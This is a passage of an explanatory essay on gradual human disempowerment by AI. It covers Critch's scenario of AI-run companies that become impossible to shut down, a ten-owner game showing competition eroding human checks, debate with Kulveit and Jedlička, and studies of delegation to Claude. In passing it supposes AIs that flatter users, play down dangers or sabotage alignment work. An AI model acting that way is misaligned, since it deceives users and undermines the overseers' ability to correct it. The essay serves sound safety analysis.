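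Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them happy, and it is hard to prove harm in court when customers are doing so well. In one version, some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Eventually the companies no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

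Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves. He compares the economy to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI would not change where the economy was heading, because a competitor would take over its part. Critch would therefore also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

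The last step, in which people run out of breathable air, is the least convincing because it requires every government with an army to fail to act through many years of visible damage. But people could lose control long before that, once nobody could shut the companies down.

### Why obedience may not be enough

In Critch's story, the companies' real goals came from their training and are opaque, so one could blame the damage on misaligned AI alone. But competition can do similar damage even when every machine obeys its owner.

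Suppose ten companies, each with one owner, are deciding whether to remove human checks from their work. An owner who removes them gains 5 units, but this weakens people's control over the economy, so all ten owners lose 1 unit each. Removing the checks therefore leaves an owner 4 units better off, whatever the others do. If all ten remove them, each owner gains 5 units and loses 10, ending up 5 worse off. A perfectly honest AI adviser would still correctly tell each owner that they would gain by removing the checks. In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud likewise argues that competition can become a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them.

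An honest adviser would add that all ten owners would be better off if they agreed to keep the checks. A fine of slightly more than 4 would be enough to enforce this agreement. So the outcome depends on whether people ask for such advice, believe it and act on it together.

### Whether honest advice would save people

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) argues with fair confidence that at least some people would avoid losing control, since only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them will have a truthful superintelligent assistant to warn them if they are about to lose power. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The essay's guess is that all humans losing control despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused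 by misaligned AI.

Critch is far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal guesses. Critch's estimate also covers cases where alignment fails, so the two are not direct opposites.

The essay's economic objection is that people would still have money, as owners of the machines or through taxes on what the machines earned. They would keep paying for films, news and companions that suited them. Some would fall for manipulative AI, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

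Most of this protects only people who own a lot or hold high office. The essay accepts that everyone else could lose their influence as states and companies stopped needing them. For them, it would make little difference whether a few thousand people still had power or nobody did. So the objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose control, but much weaker against the claim that almost all would.

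Another objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could react. Voters could limit automation, and owners could insist on keeping control of their firms. But the extra time helps only if people act while their votes and property still give them power, and for much of that time cheap goods and rising incomes might leave them with little reason to act.

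Advice also helps only those who want it. Most smokers, for example, know that they should stop. Drexler conceded that clients may prefer an appealing adviser to a good one. The essay imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies, where people increasingly buy AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful AIs are still for sale, but most people dismiss their warnings as attacks by a rival camp. The people who take the warnings seriously start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

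According to the essay, such half-aligned AIs would be unlikely to last. Millions of them would be working on alignment at great speed, so they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Even if they solved it, people would not necessarily buy the solution.

The essay also questions whether people should want to keep making decisions. If AIs become far wiser than people, insisting on human decisions could be like letting a ten-year-old run a company. People could delegate nearly everything and remain in control if they could still take back what they had delegated. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would gradually lose this ability, because they would have lost their money, skills and bargaining power.

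Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AIs may own, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them when others don't may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

### Whether people would put up with it

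In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who in 2025 described how manipulation, surveillance, job losses and other harms might build up until society collapsed. He says both accounts include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and neither covers organised resistance in much depth.

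People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than the textile workers did. He imagines a bloc of people who depend on AI for their living opposing a bloc of people who have lost their jobs or freedom to it. He also thinks the whole world is unlikely to lose control gradually in the same way, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

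He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI before any superintelligence exists. A prediction that humans will lose control could then lead people to prevent it. He grants that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whatever it was meant to overthrow.

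His criticism is fair, and conflict seems much more likely than a smooth decline. But his examples also support Kulveit and colleagues, since resistance tends to work best while somebody still needs the people resisting. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. The weavers had much less, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

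A toy equation can show how this might play out. Let C be the share of control that people still have, and p the amount that automation removes each year. Then

dC/dt = 0.2 × C × (1 − C) − p

The first term is the share of control people win back each year. It grows with the control they have lost, which gives them a reason to fight, and with the control they still have, which gives them the means. It peaks at 5 percentage points a year, when people have half of the control.

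In an example with invented numbers, if automation removes 4 points a year, people's control falls to about 72% and stays there. If it removes 6 points, their control keeps falling and reaches zero after about 51 years. For about 33 of those years, people would have between 70% and 30% of the control and would be losing less than 2 points a year, which they could easily mistake for a stable compromise. Resistance could therefore either stop the loss of control or only delay it, and people might find it hard to tell which was happening.

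### What people already hand over

Kulveit and colleagues want someone to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured narrower things, such as what people ask chatbots to do.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared samples of conversations with Claude taken about eight months apart. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39%. The trend isn't steady, since a follow-up report in January 2026 found that working together with Claude was again more common than delegating to it. Such delegation also often has little to do with control. Someone who asks a chatbot to format a table, for example, can see the result and change it.

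*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, comes closer to the question. They used an automated method to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, people let Claude write an entire message to a partner and apparently sent it unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and the problem had grown over time. A service with 100 million conversations a week could still have tens of thousands of severe cases. Users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, which gives companies a commercial reason not to prevent them.

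People who delegate a task may also become worse at it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused part of the drop. But if the doctors lost some skill within months, people might find it hard to take back decisions that machines had been making for decades.

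These studies show that people will hand over personal judgements as well as chores, and that they may like doing so. None of the studies shows that people are losing control of an economy or a state.

### One power or many

Competition drives most of this process, so the number of powers matters. In the example of the ten companies, removing the checks does 10 units of harm in total and earns the company that does it 5. If n equal powers share the harm, each bears 10/n, and removing the checks is profitable when

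5 > 10/n

which means when there are more than two powers. With ten, each gains 4 by going ahead. Two would break even, and a single power would lose 5. Critch likewise thinks that runaway factories are more likely to develop among many competing powers than under one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

A single power could therefore halt the process without worrying that a rival would overtake it. But the calculation holds only if the power itself suffers the harm. If ordinary people suffer the harm and the ruler doesn't care about them, a single power gains the full 5, and no other state can shelter the people who object. A world government that began as a democracy might also complete the process by accident, if it automated its tax base, its police and its courts one at a time.

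Two or three large states might have the best chance of stopping in time, since each would bear much of the harm and would have only one or two others to watch. They would still have to agree on what to limit, and a limit on handing decisions to machines is harder to check than a limit on chips. If there were very many powers, some communities would probably choose to keep people in charge. They could offer others a refuge and a working example, but only if their more automated neighbours left them alone.
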